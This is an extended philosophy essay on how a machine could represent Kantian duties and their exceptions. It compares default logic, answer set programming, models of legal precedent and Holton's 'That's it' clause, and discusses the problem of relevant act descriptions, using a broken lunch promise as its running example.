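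Horty also lets a weaker default exclude a stronger one, which the philosopher John Pollock thought impossible. In Horty's legal example, the word of a jailhouse informant might be enough to discredit a better witness. In a rule base of duties, the risk is that some minor rule could exclude the duty to save a life. Horty tentatively suggests protecting a default by writing the protection into its conclusion. Here δ2 would become E → H ∧ ¬Out(δ2), and a weaker default could no longer exclude it.

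### Defaults from rejected maxims

The universalization test only rules out particular maxims, so a builder has to infer δ1 from the failure of the usual maxims for breaking promises. δ1 omits the purposes stated in those maxims, so it covers more cases than they do. It needs exceptions because the maxim of missing the lunch to save a life passes the test. The rejected maxim of never helping anyone can similarly support δ2, provided that the discretion Kant allows about when to help does not extend to this case.

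On this approach the defaults summarize Kant's test and do not replace it. In *The Shape of Ethics*, an undergraduate thesis, Barrish (2018) makes the related proposal that Kant's account of maxims explains why something is a good reason, while principles that admit exceptions are "valuable heuristics" for finding out what is right. Barrish draws on Jonathan Dancy, who argues that the same feature can count for an act in one case and against it in another. For example, the fact that an act makes somebody happy is usually a reason to do it, but a torturer's pleasure seems to make the torture worse. Dancy concludes that morality has no need of principles, and Horty's *Reasons as Defaults* (2007) applies default logic to this argument. With exclusion, a general principle can have such exceptions, since the builder can keep the default about happiness and exclude it when the happiness comes from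 cruelty.

The priority δ1 < δ2 is harder to get from the test, because a maxim either passes or fails, with no degrees of failure. Horty lists specificity, reliability, authority and our own reasoning as sources of priorities. Specificity ranks a rule about penguins above a rule about birds because every penguin is a bird, but promises and emergencies can each occur without the other. Reliability ranks witnesses, and authority ranks officers or courts, whose precedents can also supply priorities, but neither ranks two duties that come from the same test.

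Treating Kant's distinction between perfect and imperfect duties as a ranking gives the wrong answer here. Keeping a promise is usually classed as a perfect duty and helping as an imperfect one, so if perfect duties always took priority, the promiser would have to go to lunch instead of helping.

This leaves our own reasoning, and Horty shows how a machine could do some of it. He lets defaults have conclusions about priorities, so a reasoner works out the ranking while applying it. Suppose one such default ranks a threat to life above an appointment, a second ranks perfect duties above imperfect ones, and a third ranks the first default above the second. The theory then has one proper scenario, in which the promiser helps. But the universalization test doesn't supply the third default, just as it didn't supply δ1 < δ2, so the builder still has to justify a priority, now at a higher level.

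The test can help if the builder applies it to the conflict itself. If the maxim of walking past the dying person to keep one's word fails, the builder is justified in ranking δ2 above δ1 in such cases. The builder has then specified the maxim for those cases and recorded the result as a priority.

### Programs with defeasible rules

Proposals for Kantian machines differ over where exceptions enter. *Deontological Machine Ethics* (Powers, 2005) describes a machine that sorts prospective acts into forbidden, permissible and obligatory by checking their maxims for consistency. The builder could add subsidiary maxims and "buttressing" rules. Powers worries that without them the test may forbid only obviously contradictory maxims, and notes that inference with such rules may be nonmonotonic.

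In the 2006 article, Powers considers a nonmonotonic version of the test and cites the computer scientist Raymond Reiter's 1980 default logic, from which Horty's theory also descends. A Kantian machine might need defaults even before any duties conflict. The verdict on false promising depends on the prediction that lenders stop believing people who never repay, and that prediction is a rule with exceptions, as Millgram's airline passengers show. So the commonsense rules behind the test, the duties it produces, or both could be defeasible. A builder who wants strict exceptions to duties may still need nonmonotonic reasoning about how people behave.

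Wright (2018), in *Rightful Machines*, proposes answer set programming, a way of writing rules that a solver can run efficiently. The lunch case could look like this:

```
go   :- promised, not life_at_risk.
help :- life_at_risk.
```

The symbol ":-" means "if", and "not" means that nothing in the program establishes the statement after it. An answer set is a set of conclusions that the rules support when everything outside the set counts as not established. If the only fact is "promised", the answer set contains "go". If the builder adds "life_at_risk", "help" replaces "go". As in specification, the exception is written inside the rule, but the program can conclude "go" without first proving that nobody's life is at risk. Its reasoning is nonmonotonic because adding a fact can remove a conclusion.

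Wright thinks, with reservations, that this approach can satisfy Kant's demand that enforceable duties be consistent. Two earlier programs modeled moral conflicts in a similar way. One modeled a conflict between truthfulness and philanthropy, and the other modeled variations of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone diverts it toward one. Wright argues that both neglected the difference between duties of right, which a state may enforce, and duties of ethics, which nobody can enforce because nobody can be forced to act for ethical reasons. In Wright's own version of the conflict over truthfulness, based on Kant's essay about lying from philanthropy, the duty to be truthful cannot be overridden.

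Wright also adopts Kant's view that public law takes precedence over individual ethical judgment, because without a shared authority people would each enforce their own view of everyone's rights. This priority doesn't come from the universalization test. It settles some conflicts but doesn't easily apply to the lunch promise. A promise creates a legal duty only if it meets public criteria for a contract, such as offer, acceptance and consideration, and a lunch date usually doesn't. If a delivery robot were under contract, though, strictly applying the priority would require it to pass the dying person unless the law allowed for the emergency. Wright would presumably want the law to do so.

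Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024), in *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts*, use Reiter's defaults for a different purpose, to track what another person believes people should do, based on what that person has said over time. A Reiter default lets the system infer a consequent if the system has established the default's prerequisite and its beliefs do not contradict any of the default's justifications. For example, if someone says that you must wear a helmet on a bike, the system infers that they think you must wear head protection when cycling at night.

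A duty to do something specific implies a duty to do the more general thing, so a duty to help cook implies a duty to help. A prohibition instead implies prohibitions on more specific acts, so "do not help me cook" also rules out helping with the vegetables. A later statement blocks these inferences where it contradicts them. If your sister says that you must help cook on Monday and then that you cannot help in the morning, the system concludes that helping on Monday morning is impermissible. Olson and colleagues prove that when two norms directly conflict, the later one overrides the earlier one wherever their contexts overlap.

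They also show that some apparent conflicts aren't conflicts. If someone says that you must cook on Monday and that helping to cook in the morning is optional, the two norms are compatible, because a duty to cook does not require any one way of cooking. Programmers often treat such norms as clashing and prefer the more specific one.

Preferring the latest statement suits a machine that is tracking a friend's wishes. If the friend says "come at noon" and then "make it one o'clock", the promiser should arrive at one. But this rule would be a poor way to rank Kantian duties, because neither the duty to keep promises nor the duty to help is more recent than the other. If the friend called again during the rescue and insisted on lunch, that demand wouldn't outweigh the duty to help just because it was newer.

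### Can a Kantian duty lose?

An objector can accept this logic but deny that it describes duties in Kant's sense, because Kant treats duty as a kind of necessity. If something outweighed the promise to go to lunch, the promiser did not have to go. On this view, a duty that can be outweighed is only a consideration in deciding whether to go, like the quality of the food.

Kant answers much of this question in the *Metaphysics of Morals* (6:224). He argues that duties cannot conflict, because two opposed rules cannot both be necessary. But a person can have two grounds of obligation, one of which is not enough to put the person under an obligation. When such grounds conflict, he says, the stronger ground prevails, not the stronger obligation.

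Horty's definitions fit this distinction well, since a triggered default can represent a ground of obligation and a binding default can represent an obligation. After the dying person appears, the promiser has two triggered defaults but only one binding default, so two grounds conflict but no obligations do. This works only if the defaults are ranked completely enough. With no ranking, the bold reasoner described above would accept both that the promiser ought to go and that the promiser ought to stay. Kant rules this out, so a Kantian builder can't use that policy. Kant also bans exceptions to the advantage of inclination, so no default that rests only on what the promiser would like may outrank one that rests on a duty.

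The reply weakens the general duty, because "keep your promises" now states a ground of obligation, which becomes an obligation only when nothing defeats it. Timmermann (2013), in *Kantian Dilemmas?*, preserves as much of the duty's force as possible. Timmermann agrees that Kant leaves no room for genuine dilemmas and that only grounds conflict, but holds that a losing ground is more than a first impression, because it results from a valid argument that the person correctly judges to apply to the situation. In the lunch case, the argument that you should go because you promised is sound as far as it goes. Timmermann admits that it is difficult to determine in theory what makes one ground stronger than another, so Kant's remark allows grounds to be ranked but doesn't provide the ranking.

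Scholars also disagree about which duties can be overridden. Mark White holds that for Kant an imperfect duty can sometimes override a perfect one because it has a stronger ground. In Cato Unbound's *Kant vs. White on Conflicts of Duty* (2016), a critic who does not claim to be a Kant scholar found this surprising and asked for evidence. White pointed to 6:224, but that passage is weak evidence for either side because it ranks grounds by strength without mentioning perfect or imperfect duties.

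Timmermann's reading limits the reply differently, because he thinks conflicts of grounds arise only among ethical duties. Kant discusses promising under enforceable right, and he calls juridical duties strict in a section heading of *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics*. If every promise created a juridical duty, the reply from 6:224 would not cover the lunch. On Wright's account of contracts, however, a lunch date creates no legal duty, so its ground can probably be overridden, though a promise to repay a loan is a harder case.

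### What the losing duty leaves behind

Most people would think the promiser still owes an explanation, and perhaps another lunch, to the friend left waiting at the restaurant. Ross thought someone who rightly breaks a promise should feel compunction, though not shame, and should make it up to the other person somehow. Timmermann also thinks grounds of obligation can account for what remains after a conflict, including a form of agent-regret, the regret people feel about something they did even when they were not at fault.

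Some formal systems do not preserve this remainder. An exception can make the general obligation disappear, and then nobody can check whether a person has complied with it. Parent (2026), in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics*, calls this problem the drowning effect and illustrates it with table manners. You ought not to eat with your fingers, but if you are served asparagus, you ought to.

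On a standard semantics for conditional obligation, "you ought to do B if A" is true when the best worlds where A holds are worlds where B holds. The asparagus rules then entail that you ought not to be served asparagus. Nobody eats with their fingers in the best worlds, but people do in the best asparagus worlds, so no asparagus world is among the best. The same reasoning implies that, in the lunch case, nobody ought to be dying on the promiser's route. The inference is bad even though this conclusion sounds reasonable, because the same inference would imply that any circumstance that creates an exception ought not to occur, even being served asparagus.

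Parent's solution ranks worlds separately by how ideal and how normal they are. An unusual case then need not be a bad one, and the general obligation still holds. Following a method by James Delgrande, Parent also does not count an obligation as violated when someone complies with a more specific obligation that overrides it. So the promiser who stays to help has violated no obligation, and the explanation they owe isn't compensation for a wrong.

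In Horty's system, the remainder consists of the defaults that are triggered but not binding. After the emergency, it contains δ1. To turn this into a duty to explain, the builder can add a default δ4 = P ∧ ¬G → X, where X means that the promiser explains the absence to the friend. The facts alone do not trigger δ4, but once δ2 leads to H, which rules out G, the premise of δ4 holds and the promiser should also explain.

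This duty does not follow from δ1, so it needs its own support. A maxim of saying nothing to avoid an awkward call doesn't obviously defeat its own purpose when everyone acts on it. The better argument is probably that anyone who relies on other people's promises has an interest in learning why one wasn't kept, in which case the duty to explain would be imperfect.

The builder also has to keep δ4 from applying too widely. If the friend called off the lunch and the promiser stayed at home, P and ¬G would both be true, and δ4 would require the promiser to explain an absence the friend had already excused. The friend's call should therefore exclude δ4 along with δ1.

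## Do the two methods ever give different verdicts?

Under both specification and defeat, the promiser should miss the lunch and save the dying person. That doesn't show that the two methods always agree, though they may seem to be two ways of writing the same thing. A reviewer of Luis Duarte d'Almeida's *Allowing for Exceptions*, a book about defenses and exceptions in law, asks whether "Keep off the grass, unless authorized" differs importantly from "No unauthorized entry onto the grass". Both keep the same people off the grass, though the first states an exception and the second builds the condition into the rule.

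The closest formal answer comes from work on precedent, the practice by which past decisions constrain later courts. Horty's *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* (2015) presents two models of precedent. In the rule-revision model, a court announces a rule and later courts may add exceptions to it. In the priority model, a court ranks the reasons on each side of a case, and later courts may extend the ranking but not contradict it. Horty argues that the two models permit the same decisions. Revising a rule resembles specification and ranking reasons resembles defeat, but the result is about courts, and showing how far it applies to maxims would require a separate argument.

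### Factors, cases and consistency

Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, defines the terms of the priority model. A factor is a relevant fact that favors one of two outcomes, and a situation X is a set of factors. A reason is a set of factors that all favor the same outcome. A case ⟨X, R, s⟩ consists of a situation X, the reason R that the court gave for its decision, and the outcome s that it chose. R must be present in X.

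Each case X ranks the court's reason R, and any stronger reason that contains R, above every reason for the other outcome that was present in X. A set of past cases is consistent if it never ranks one reason both above and below another. The priority model permits a new decision if adding it leaves the set consistent.

In the rule-revision model, a decision also creates the rule "if R, then s". A later court that wants to decide otherwise in a case the rule covers has to change the rule. Broughton's *Vertical precedents in formal models of precedential constraint* sets out two conditions on such changes, first stated by the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. The court may only narrow the rule, and the narrowed rule must still give the original outcome in every earlier case where a court applied the original rule. In Horty's formal version, the added exceptions must be reasons for the opposite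 outcome.

For the lunch promise, the outcomes are "keep" and "miss". Let p be the fact that the promiser has promised to come, which favors "keep". Let d be the fact that someone's life is in danger, which favors "miss". Let r be the fact that another capable rescuer is already there, which favors "keep". Here d can't be "someone will die without the promiser's help", because that would be false once the other rescuer arrived.

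### Three cases in both models

The promiser can play the part of the court. The table shows the rules and the ranking after each decision.

| Situation | Decision and reason | Rules afterwards | Added to the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| {p} | Keep, because of {p} | p → keep | ∅ < {p} |
| {p, d} | Miss, because of {d} | p ∧ ¬d → keep; d → miss | {p} < {d} |
| {p, d, r} | Keep, because of {p, r} | p ∧ ¬d → keep; d ∧ ¬(p ∧ r) → miss; p ∧ r → keep | {d} < {p, r} |

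In the first situation there is no reason to miss the lunch, so the ranking gains only the trivial entry that a promise outranks no reason. In the second, the rule "p → keep" applies, and the promiser adds the exception "unless d". Under the narrowed rule, the promiser must still go to lunch in the first situation, so both conditions hold. The priority model also permits the decision, because no earlier case involved weighing a promise against a danger to life.

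In the third situation, the rule "d → miss" applies, and the promiser adds the exception "unless p and r". The rule still requires the rescue in the second situation, where nobody else could help. The ranking gains {d} < {p, r}. This is consistent with {p} < {d} because a promise together with another rescuer is a stronger reason than a promise alone.

The models did not generate these decisions. In the second situation, both would also have permitted the promiser to go to lunch and let the person die. That decision would have produced the entry {d} < {p}, and both models would then have required the promiser to do the same next time. Because the models check a decision against earlier ones, someone still has to get the first decision right without their help.

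### A decision that both models forbid

Suppose someone's life is in danger, no other rescuer is there, and the friend phones to say they are running late. Call the last fact l. It favors missing the lunch, since a late friend loses less if the promiser doesn't come. The promiser still wants to go because of the promise.

In the rule-revision model, the rule "d ∧ ¬(p ∧ r) → miss" applies to the situation. To go to lunch, the promiser would have to add an exception that is a reason for keeping the promise, and the only one present is p. But Raz's second condition rules out adding "unless p", because the rule would then not apply in the second situation, where there was also a promise and the promiser rightly missed the lunch. In the priority model, going to lunch would add {d} < {p}, which contradicts {p} < {d}. So both models forbid going to lunch.

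The two models always forbid the same decisions, because in both, two opposite decisions clash exactly when the reason for each was also present in the other situation. In the rule-revision model, each rule then applies to the other situation, so each needs an exception for the other's reason. But that reason was also present in the rule's own situation, so the exception would stop the rule from applying there. In the priority model, each decision ranks its own reason above the other's, and the two rankings contradict each other. If one of the reasons was absent from the other situation, the rule from that situation can include an exception for it, and the decision made there never ranked that reason below its own.

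### What the result assumes

Both models take the list of factors and the description of each case as given. Suppose the builder replaces r with n, the fact that nobody else can help, which favors missing the lunch. The second situation becomes {p, d, n} and the third becomes {p, d}. If the promiser's reason in the second situation was {d}, both models forbid going to lunch in the third, even though another rescuer is there. If the reason was {d, n}, both permit it. The models agree under either description, but their verdict depends on the description and reason the builder stored.

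Mullins studies courts that try to repair this sort of problem afterwards by treating extra facts of an old case as if they had been necessary to its outcome. Here the promiser would go back and replace {d} with {d, n}. Mullins proves that if courts could always do this, the priority model would collapse into a weaker one, in which a past case binds a court only if the new case has every factor that favored the old outcome and no new factor against it. The reason the earlier court gave would then make no difference. Mullins therefore regards the practice as a constrained way of overruling a case and argues for limits on it.

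A builder might avoid the problem by counting the absence of a factor in favor of the other side. But Mullins points out that lacking information about a fact differs from knowing that the fact is false, and that an absence can be neutral. For example, bribing a company's employee counts against someone accused of stealing its trade secrets, but not having bribed anyone doesn't count in their favor.

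The models also assume that each factor always favors the same outcome. Dancy's case of the torturer's pleasure is a counterexample. Even r, the presence of another rescuer, fits the assumption awkwardly, because it weakens the reason to stay but isn't a reason to go to a restaurant. The models can represent this only by counting r in favor of keeping the promise.

The two precedent models also require every case to end in either "keep" or "miss". If the friend calls off the lunch, neither is a duty. Horty's default theory excludes the promise and leaves the promiser free either way, and a specified maxim does the same with the condition "and my friend has not released me". Specification and defeat therefore still agree about the case, and the wrong verdict comes from a limit of the precedent models.

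The argument for equivalence also assumes that reasoning goes from factors to a decision in one step. People often have to settle an intermediate question first, such as whether "I'll try to come" was a promise. Broughton notes that someone has already done legal analysis by the time a dispute appears as a list of factors, and that courts avoid many unwelcome precedents at that earlier stage. The argument doesn't cover disagreements at that stage. If the rules lead to an intermediate conclusion and an exception attaches to it, the equivalence would need a new proof.

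Factors are also either present or absent. If d is the only factor for danger, the promiser has to miss the lunch for a sprained ankle as well as for a drowning. Adding a threshold helps, but someone has to choose it. Broughton and Mullins both mention models that use degrees instead, but don't use degrees in their own.

Finally, the rule-revision model requires the power to revise rules. Broughton argues that courts in the United States have roughly this power over their own precedents but must strictly follow the rules of higher courts. If a higher court had set the rule "p → keep", a lower court facing {p, d} would have to rule that the promiser must go to lunch. A specifier who may not edit an inherited rule is in the same position, and in that case the two methods give different verdicts.

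### From courts to maxims

The proof uses only factors, reasons and outcomes, so it doesn't depend on anything specific to courts. Horty's *The Logic of Precedent* (2025) applies the account to the practice of making exceptions to general rules. So if a Kantian decides a set of cases with the universalization test and records the results both as rules with exceptions and as a ranking of grounds, the two records will permit the same further decisions, as long as the assumptions above hold.

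But a precedent binds because a court with authority decided it, even if it decided badly. Someone who once walked past a dying person to keep a lunch promise has no duty to be consistent with that choice. For the result to apply to maxims, the stored cases have to be verdicts of the universalization test, and a builder who finds a mistaken verdict has to remove it.

The models also permit much more than Kant's test does. Suppose the promised lunch is for the friend's birthday, a fact b that favors keeping the promise. No earlier case included b, so in the situation {p, d, b} both models permit the promiser to go to lunch because of {p, b}, just as they permitted it because of {p, r}. The models treat a birthday and another rescuer alike, but the universalization test distinguishes them. If everyone let people die in order to attend birthday lunches, nobody could count on being rescued, but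 people in danger would still get help if everyone left a rescue to a capable person who was already carrying it out. A Kantian therefore has to test each new factor, which the formal models cannot do.

Maxims also include purposes, which factors leave out. One person may miss the lunch to rescue someone, and another may miss it to film the accident. They may face the same situation {p, d}, and both models record the outcome "miss" for each. A builder could make "miss in order to rescue" a separate outcome, but the equivalence argument would then need to be extended to more than two outcomes.

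If the verdicts on concrete cases come from the test, recording them as exceptions or as priorities therefore makes no difference to what they permit. The methods can still disagree if the priorities come from somewhere else, such as the ranking of perfect duties above imperfect ones, under which the promiser must go to lunch. That disagreement is about where the ranking comes from and would remain even if both methods used the same logic.

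### A strict rule that ends with "That's it"

Horty's result allows rules to gain exceptions over time. Some philosophers have looked for a rule that is strict from the start but still leaves room for unforeseen exceptions. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a case similar to the lunch promise, in which someone could keep a promise to visit a friend only by neglecting a person who is dangerously ill. Hart thought that the rule about promises survives, although nobody could list all its exceptions, because a rule that ends with "unless …" is still a rule.

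Holton (2010), in *The Exception Proves the Rule*, tries to say what comes after the "unless". A complete list is impossible if Hart is right, and "unless there is reason not to" is trivial. Holton instead adds a clause called "That's it", which states that no other true rule and facts supersede the ones in the argument. One argument supersedes another if its facts include all of the other's facts and something more, and its verdict is incompatible with the other's. The promiser's argument becomes:

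1. I have promised to go to lunch.
2. Anyone who has promised to go to lunch must go, if That's it.
3. That's it.
4. So I must go to lunch.

When the promiser meets the dying person, a second argument includes the danger as a premise and concludes that the promiser must not go. It supersedes the first, so premise 3 was false. The first argument is still valid, so the logic is monotonic. If another rescuer is present, a third argument that includes this fact supersedes the second. Holton's method therefore gives the same verdicts as the table if the right rules exist.

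That condition matters because a superseding argument has to include all the earlier facts. Suppose there are only two rules, "if you have promised, and That's it, go" and "if a life is in danger, and That's it, stay". Neither argument includes the other's facts, so neither supersedes the other, and the promiser must both go and stay. Somebody has to supply a rule for cases with both a promise and a danger, just as somebody using specification has to test a maxim that contains both.

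*Exceptions and Supersession* rejects Holton's proposal as another unsatisfactory attempt to combine the plausible ideas that legal rules are universal conditionals and that they have exceptions. Holton reports that Horty had earlier objected to a similar proposal because possible exceptions are open-ended, so nobody can verify that none of them holds. Horty recommended default logic instead. Holton concedes that his account is not a procedure for reaching decisions, and says that such rules serve to confirm a judgment already made and to justify it to others.

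Horty's objection seems decisive for a machine if "That's it" has to range over every moral truth. A machine using Holton's rule needs premise 3 before it can conclude that it should go to lunch, and it cannot prove that premise. A machine using defaults doesn't need it. The builder could limit "That's it" to facts and rules already in the rule base, so that the machine could check it. But adding a fact might then make premise 3 false, so the machine would have to withdraw conclusions after all. The two approaches reach the same verdict with complete information, but with incomplete information one may reach a verdict when the other can't.

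The definitions of "That's it" and supersession also refer to each other. Holton thinks this is harmless, but a programmer would need to check, because arguments that include statements about their own truth can produce paradoxes. *The Whole Truth About the Law* is more favorable to the proposal and brings a refined version of it into legal AI. It argues that the usual approaches miss disputes that matter in appeals, those about the legal understanding of exceptions.

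### Simulating defeat in a monotonic logic

Libal, Pascucci and colleagues, in *A Bimodal Simulation of Defeasibility in the Normative Domain*, avoid Holton's unverifiable premise by writing rules about what a person knows. Their logic has an operator K for "the reasoner knows that" and an operator O for "it is obligatory that". In a simplified version of their notation, the rules for the lunch promise would be:

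- Kp ∧ ¬Kd → O(go)
- Kd ∧ ¬Kr → O(help)
- Kp ∧ Kd ∧ Kr → O(go)

The reasoner first lists what they know about the situation. The system adds whatever follows from the meanings of the terms, so someone who knows there are goats on their land also knows there are animals on it. It then adds a statement of ignorance for each proposition that remains open. Before the emergency, the premises include Kp and ¬Kd, and ordinary monotonic deduction yields the duty to go. When the promiser finds the dying person, Kd replaces ¬Kd, and the duty to help follows instead of the duty to go.

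Every step of the deduction is monotonic. The premises changed because learning something removed a statement of ignorance. Libal and colleagues describe their system as monotonic in norms but not in facts. Their purpose was practical, since fast theorem provers exist for this kind of logic, but they leave testing the system's computational performance to future work. Their example is a set of rules about fences, with exceptions for land where animals live and a further exception for goats. It shows that a monotonic prover can reproduce defeat, but not that it does so faster.

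The verdict can change when a rule refers to what the promiser knows. If someone is dying around the corner and the promiser doesn't know it, the first rule still requires the promiser to go to lunch. On Holton's account the promiser had no such duty, because "That's it" was false. Kant's maxim about the false promise begins with what the man believes about his finances, so a maxim's circumstance clause seems closer to the version with K. The promiser can also follow a rule about what the promiser knows.

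### What equal verdicts leave unequal

Suppose the friend asks why the promiser never arrived. Someone who has stored only the rule "keep lunch promises when nobody's life is in danger" can reply that the promise didn't apply, but the rule doesn't show why the exception is there. A Kantian can explain the exception from the full maxim and its test, but only by keeping them along with the rule. Someone who has stored the ranking {p} < {d} can reply that the promise did count, but that a life mattered more. Horty prefers the priority model partly for this sort of reason, and argues that courts are better understood as building a shared ranking of reasons than as modifying rules.

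The losing duty is also easier to find in a ranking, where the promise remains a reason even when it is outranked. In the revised rules, "p ∧ ¬d → keep" doesn't apply during the emergency. Holton's account has a similar gap, since the argument from the promise has a false premise. Dancy objected that Holton's account cannot make sense of contributory reasons, which count toward a verdict without settling it, and Holton is unsure what to make of the objection in the moral case. In the fence example of Libal and colleagues, an owner who has goats and has already built a fence owes a fine, but the system no longer derives that the owner ought not to build one. A specifier can still add a maxim about explaining one's absence, and the default theory also needed a separate rule for that.

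The methods also differ in how much work they take to revise. In the third situation, the promiser had to edit the rule about danger and add a new rule, whereas the ranking only needed a new entry. If the builder later decides that the third verdict was wrong, deleting {d} < {p, r} corrects the ranking. Correcting the rules requires deleting "p ∧ r → keep" and also finding and removing the exception added to the rule about danger.

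A program can do this editing if the builder keeps the original cases. Horty's procedure for refining a set of cases, as Broughton describes it, takes each rule and looks for opposite decisions in situations where the rule's reason was present. It then adds an exception for each reason behind those decisions. After deleting a mistaken case, the builder can rerun the procedure to get a corrected set of rules. A builder who kept only the finished rules cannot do this, because a rule such as "d ∧ ¬(p ∧ r) → miss" doesn't show which decision its exception came from.

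## Which description of an act should be tested?

Exceptions and priorities are equivalent only once somebody has described each case. In *Modern Moral Philosophy*, Anscombe (1958) objected that Kant gives no guidance on how to describe an act. She thought his views on lying were so strict that it never occurred to him to describe an act as "a lie in such-and-such circumstances". She therefore called his test of maxims "useless without stipulations as to what shall count as a relevant description". She made the same complaint about Mill, who overlooked that acts of murder and theft can also be described in other ways.

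Nearly every act raises the question of which description to test. O'Neill (2004), in *Modern moral philosophy and the problem of relevant descriptions*, recalls an example from Anscombe's *Intention* in which a man moving his arm up and down is also pumping water into a cistern, poisoning a water supply, poisoning the people in a villa and killing a group of war criminals. All of these descriptions are true, but they differ in moral significance.

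*The problem of relevant act descriptions* (2014), a chapter of O'Neill's *Acting on Principle*, explains why choosing which description to test is a problem for any test of principles. An act falls under indefinitely many principles, because each true description of the act and the agent supplies another. A test of principles can therefore guide action only if all the principles covering an act pass, all of them fail, or there is some way to pick out the relevant one.

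### Three descriptions of the missed lunch

Suppose the promiser stops to save the dying person. Each row of the table describes that act truthfully.

| What the promiser is doing | Maxim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking a promise for something more important | When I have made a promise and something that matters more to me comes up, I will break the promise in order to deal with it. | Probably fails |
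| Saving a life | When someone will die without my help, I will help in order to save that person. | Passes |
| Missing a lunch to save a life | When I have promised to meet a friend for lunch and someone will die without my help, I will miss the lunch in order to save that person. | Passes |

If everyone broke promises whenever something mattered more to them, nobody could rely on anyone's word, which people sometimes need to do to carry out their own plans. So the act looks wrong under one true description and permissible under the other two.

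The two maxims that pass are not interchangeable either. Suppose the promise had been to bring a patient medicine she would die without. The maxim of saving a life still applies to the stranger on the way, although stopping might kill the patient. The maxim about lunch does not apply. A builder who stored one maxim instead of the other would get the same verdict in the lunch case but might get a different one in the medicine case.

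### The principle the agent acts on

O'Neill argues, in work first published in 1975, that Kant's test already specifies what to assess, namely the agent's maxim, the principle on which the agent acts or proposes to act. Other true descriptions of the act don't matter. To check whether the promiser is acting on the maxim about more important things, we could ask whether they would also have skipped the lunch for a football match they badly wanted to see. If not, they aren't acting on that maxim.

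This works well for someone deciding what to do, but an agent can misdescribe a situation. Suppose the promiser sincerely mistakes the dying person for someone asleep in the sun and walks on to keep the promise. The maxim of not waking sleepers on the way to lunch passes the test, and the person dies. Timmons, in *Decision Procedures, Moral Criteria, and the Problem of Relevant Descriptions*, says that the test then shows only that the act was subjectively right, that is, right from the agent's point of view. O'Neill accepted this limit and wrote that Kant's theory tells us "how to decide rightly rather than whether actions are right".

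She also advised agents to check their maxims for ignorance, bias and self-deception. Timmons doubts that she can give this advice without the account of relevance she thought was unavailable. Everyone is ignorant of the brain processes that produce their acts, and nobody needs to correct that before acting. Only ignorance of morally relevant facts matters, so the agent must already know which kinds of fact are relevant.

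A machine's principle is easier to find than a person's, but no easier to justify. We often have to guess why a person missed lunch, whereas a program can log the rule it applied. But the builder chose the wording of that rule, so under O'Neill's answer the builder still has to decide which description to test. A machine that judges people's conduct must work out their maxims from what they do, which is harder.

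### Relevance from the formula of humanity

O'Neill works from the formula of universal law alone. *A solution to the problem of relevant descriptions* (2013), another chapter of the same book, defends this choice by arguing that the implications of a formal requirement are easier to work out, so if the formula yields no useful results, we should at least be able to show that precisely.

Timmons instead brings in Kant's formula of humanity, which requires people to treat humanity, in themselves and in others, never merely as a means but always also as an end. He thinks this formula states what makes acts right or wrong, while the universalization test is a procedure for deciding what to do. A feature of an act or its circumstances is therefore relevant if it bears on maintaining or promoting human beings' rational agency and the capacities connected with it. A maxim should mention all and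 only the relevant features.

Kant's list of duties in the *Metaphysics of Morals* helps identify which facts are relevant. If an act is a lie, an instance of malice or a suicide, that fact is always relevant. Other facts are relevant only in some cases, such as a person's age when they are deciding how much to save. The promiser's maxim should clearly include the danger to the stranger's life but not the restaurant's menu. It is less clear whether it should include the promise, because Kant discusses promising under enforceable right and Timmons draws his list from the duties of virtue. Timmons claims only that the list is part of an account of relevance. To include a lunch date, he would need a further argument, perhaps that the friend's ability to make plans depends on it.

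If we already know which features make acts wrong, the test may seem to add little. O'Neill raises this worry about a similar proposal by Barbara Herman, who suggests that people learn "rules of moral salience" in childhood. These rules alert them to morally dangerous features of a situation without telling them what to do. O'Neill asks how much the categorical imperative adds once we have such rules, and what shows that they pick out the right features. Timmons can answer the first question by saying that the test makes people set aside their own interests and look at the act impartially. He can answer the second by pointing to the formula of humanity.

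But Timmons also says that lying always counts against an act, though in special cases it may not be decisive. A consideration of this kind works like a default rule. So a specifier who uses his account to fill in the circumstance clause already relies on a list of general considerations, like the one used by people who think general rules can be overridden. The specifier then uses the universalization test to decide what to do when several of these considerations apply.

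Timmons agrees with the philosopher R. M. Hare that nobody can identify the relevant features of a situation in a morally neutral way before evaluating it. Formal considerations exclude a few things, such as proper names and options the agent didn't have. Beyond that, calling a feature relevant already implies a moral principle. A builder therefore makes moral judgments in choosing which facts the machine records.

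### Rejecting the assumption about scope

The problem depends on the assumption that a universal principle must hold for every act of the kind it mentions. "Do not lie" is then universal only if every lie is wrong. Anyone who thinks some lies are permissible must find a narrower description that has no exceptions, which takes some moral sensitivity. If that sensitivity is good enough to pick the right description, the test seems superfluous.

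A Kantian could reject the assumption. The formula of universal law would then be an account of moral sensitivity, and nobody would need a separate ability to choose the descriptions it tests. This avoids the regress and fits the way people ordinarily talk, since someone who says that lying is wrong doesn't usually see surprise parties as a counterexample.

It is harder to see how a programmer should use the idea. Singh defines willing a maxim as doing the act wherever the circumstances hold, which assumes that a universal principle applies to every instance of its kind of act. Someone who drops that assumption must explain when the principle does not apply. Default logic explains this precisely: the principle does not apply when another consideration defeats or excludes it. But the machine's builder has to choose those considerations, and so still has to decide what is relevant.

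### One person's maxim or everyone's?

Two people who each make a lying promise to get a car have maxims of the same type. In *Individual Maxim Tokens, not Abstract Maxim Types*, Kahn (2024) argues that the test of a maxim applies to each person's own adoption of it, and that a verdict about the type can only be a generalization from those cases. According to Kahn, Kantians such as Rawls work in the opposite direction, testing the type by asking what an ideal agent could will and then applying the verdict to everyone who adopts it.

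Kahn relies partly on the wording of the formula, which tells "you" to act on maxims you can will as universal law, and partly on Kant's claim that a person's obligations come from their own will. He also argues that people with different beliefs can will different things. For example, Kahn believes that non-Euclidean geometry is consistent, so he can't will to prove it inconsistent, but Thomas Hobbes could have.

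This has an awkward consequence for the false promise. A borrower might sincerely believe that lenders will go on lending however often people cheat them. This borrower sees no conflict between getting the loan and everyone making false promises, so on Kahn's view the maxim seems to be permissible for the borrower but forbidden for better-informed people. Kahn considers a similar objection, about someone who wrongly believes that members of one group are less rational than members of another. He replies that this person may be to blame for forming the belief carelessly, and that someone who knew better and still treated the groups differently would be much worse. This is a reasonable reply about self-deception, but it doesn't cover a borrower who has made an honest mistake.

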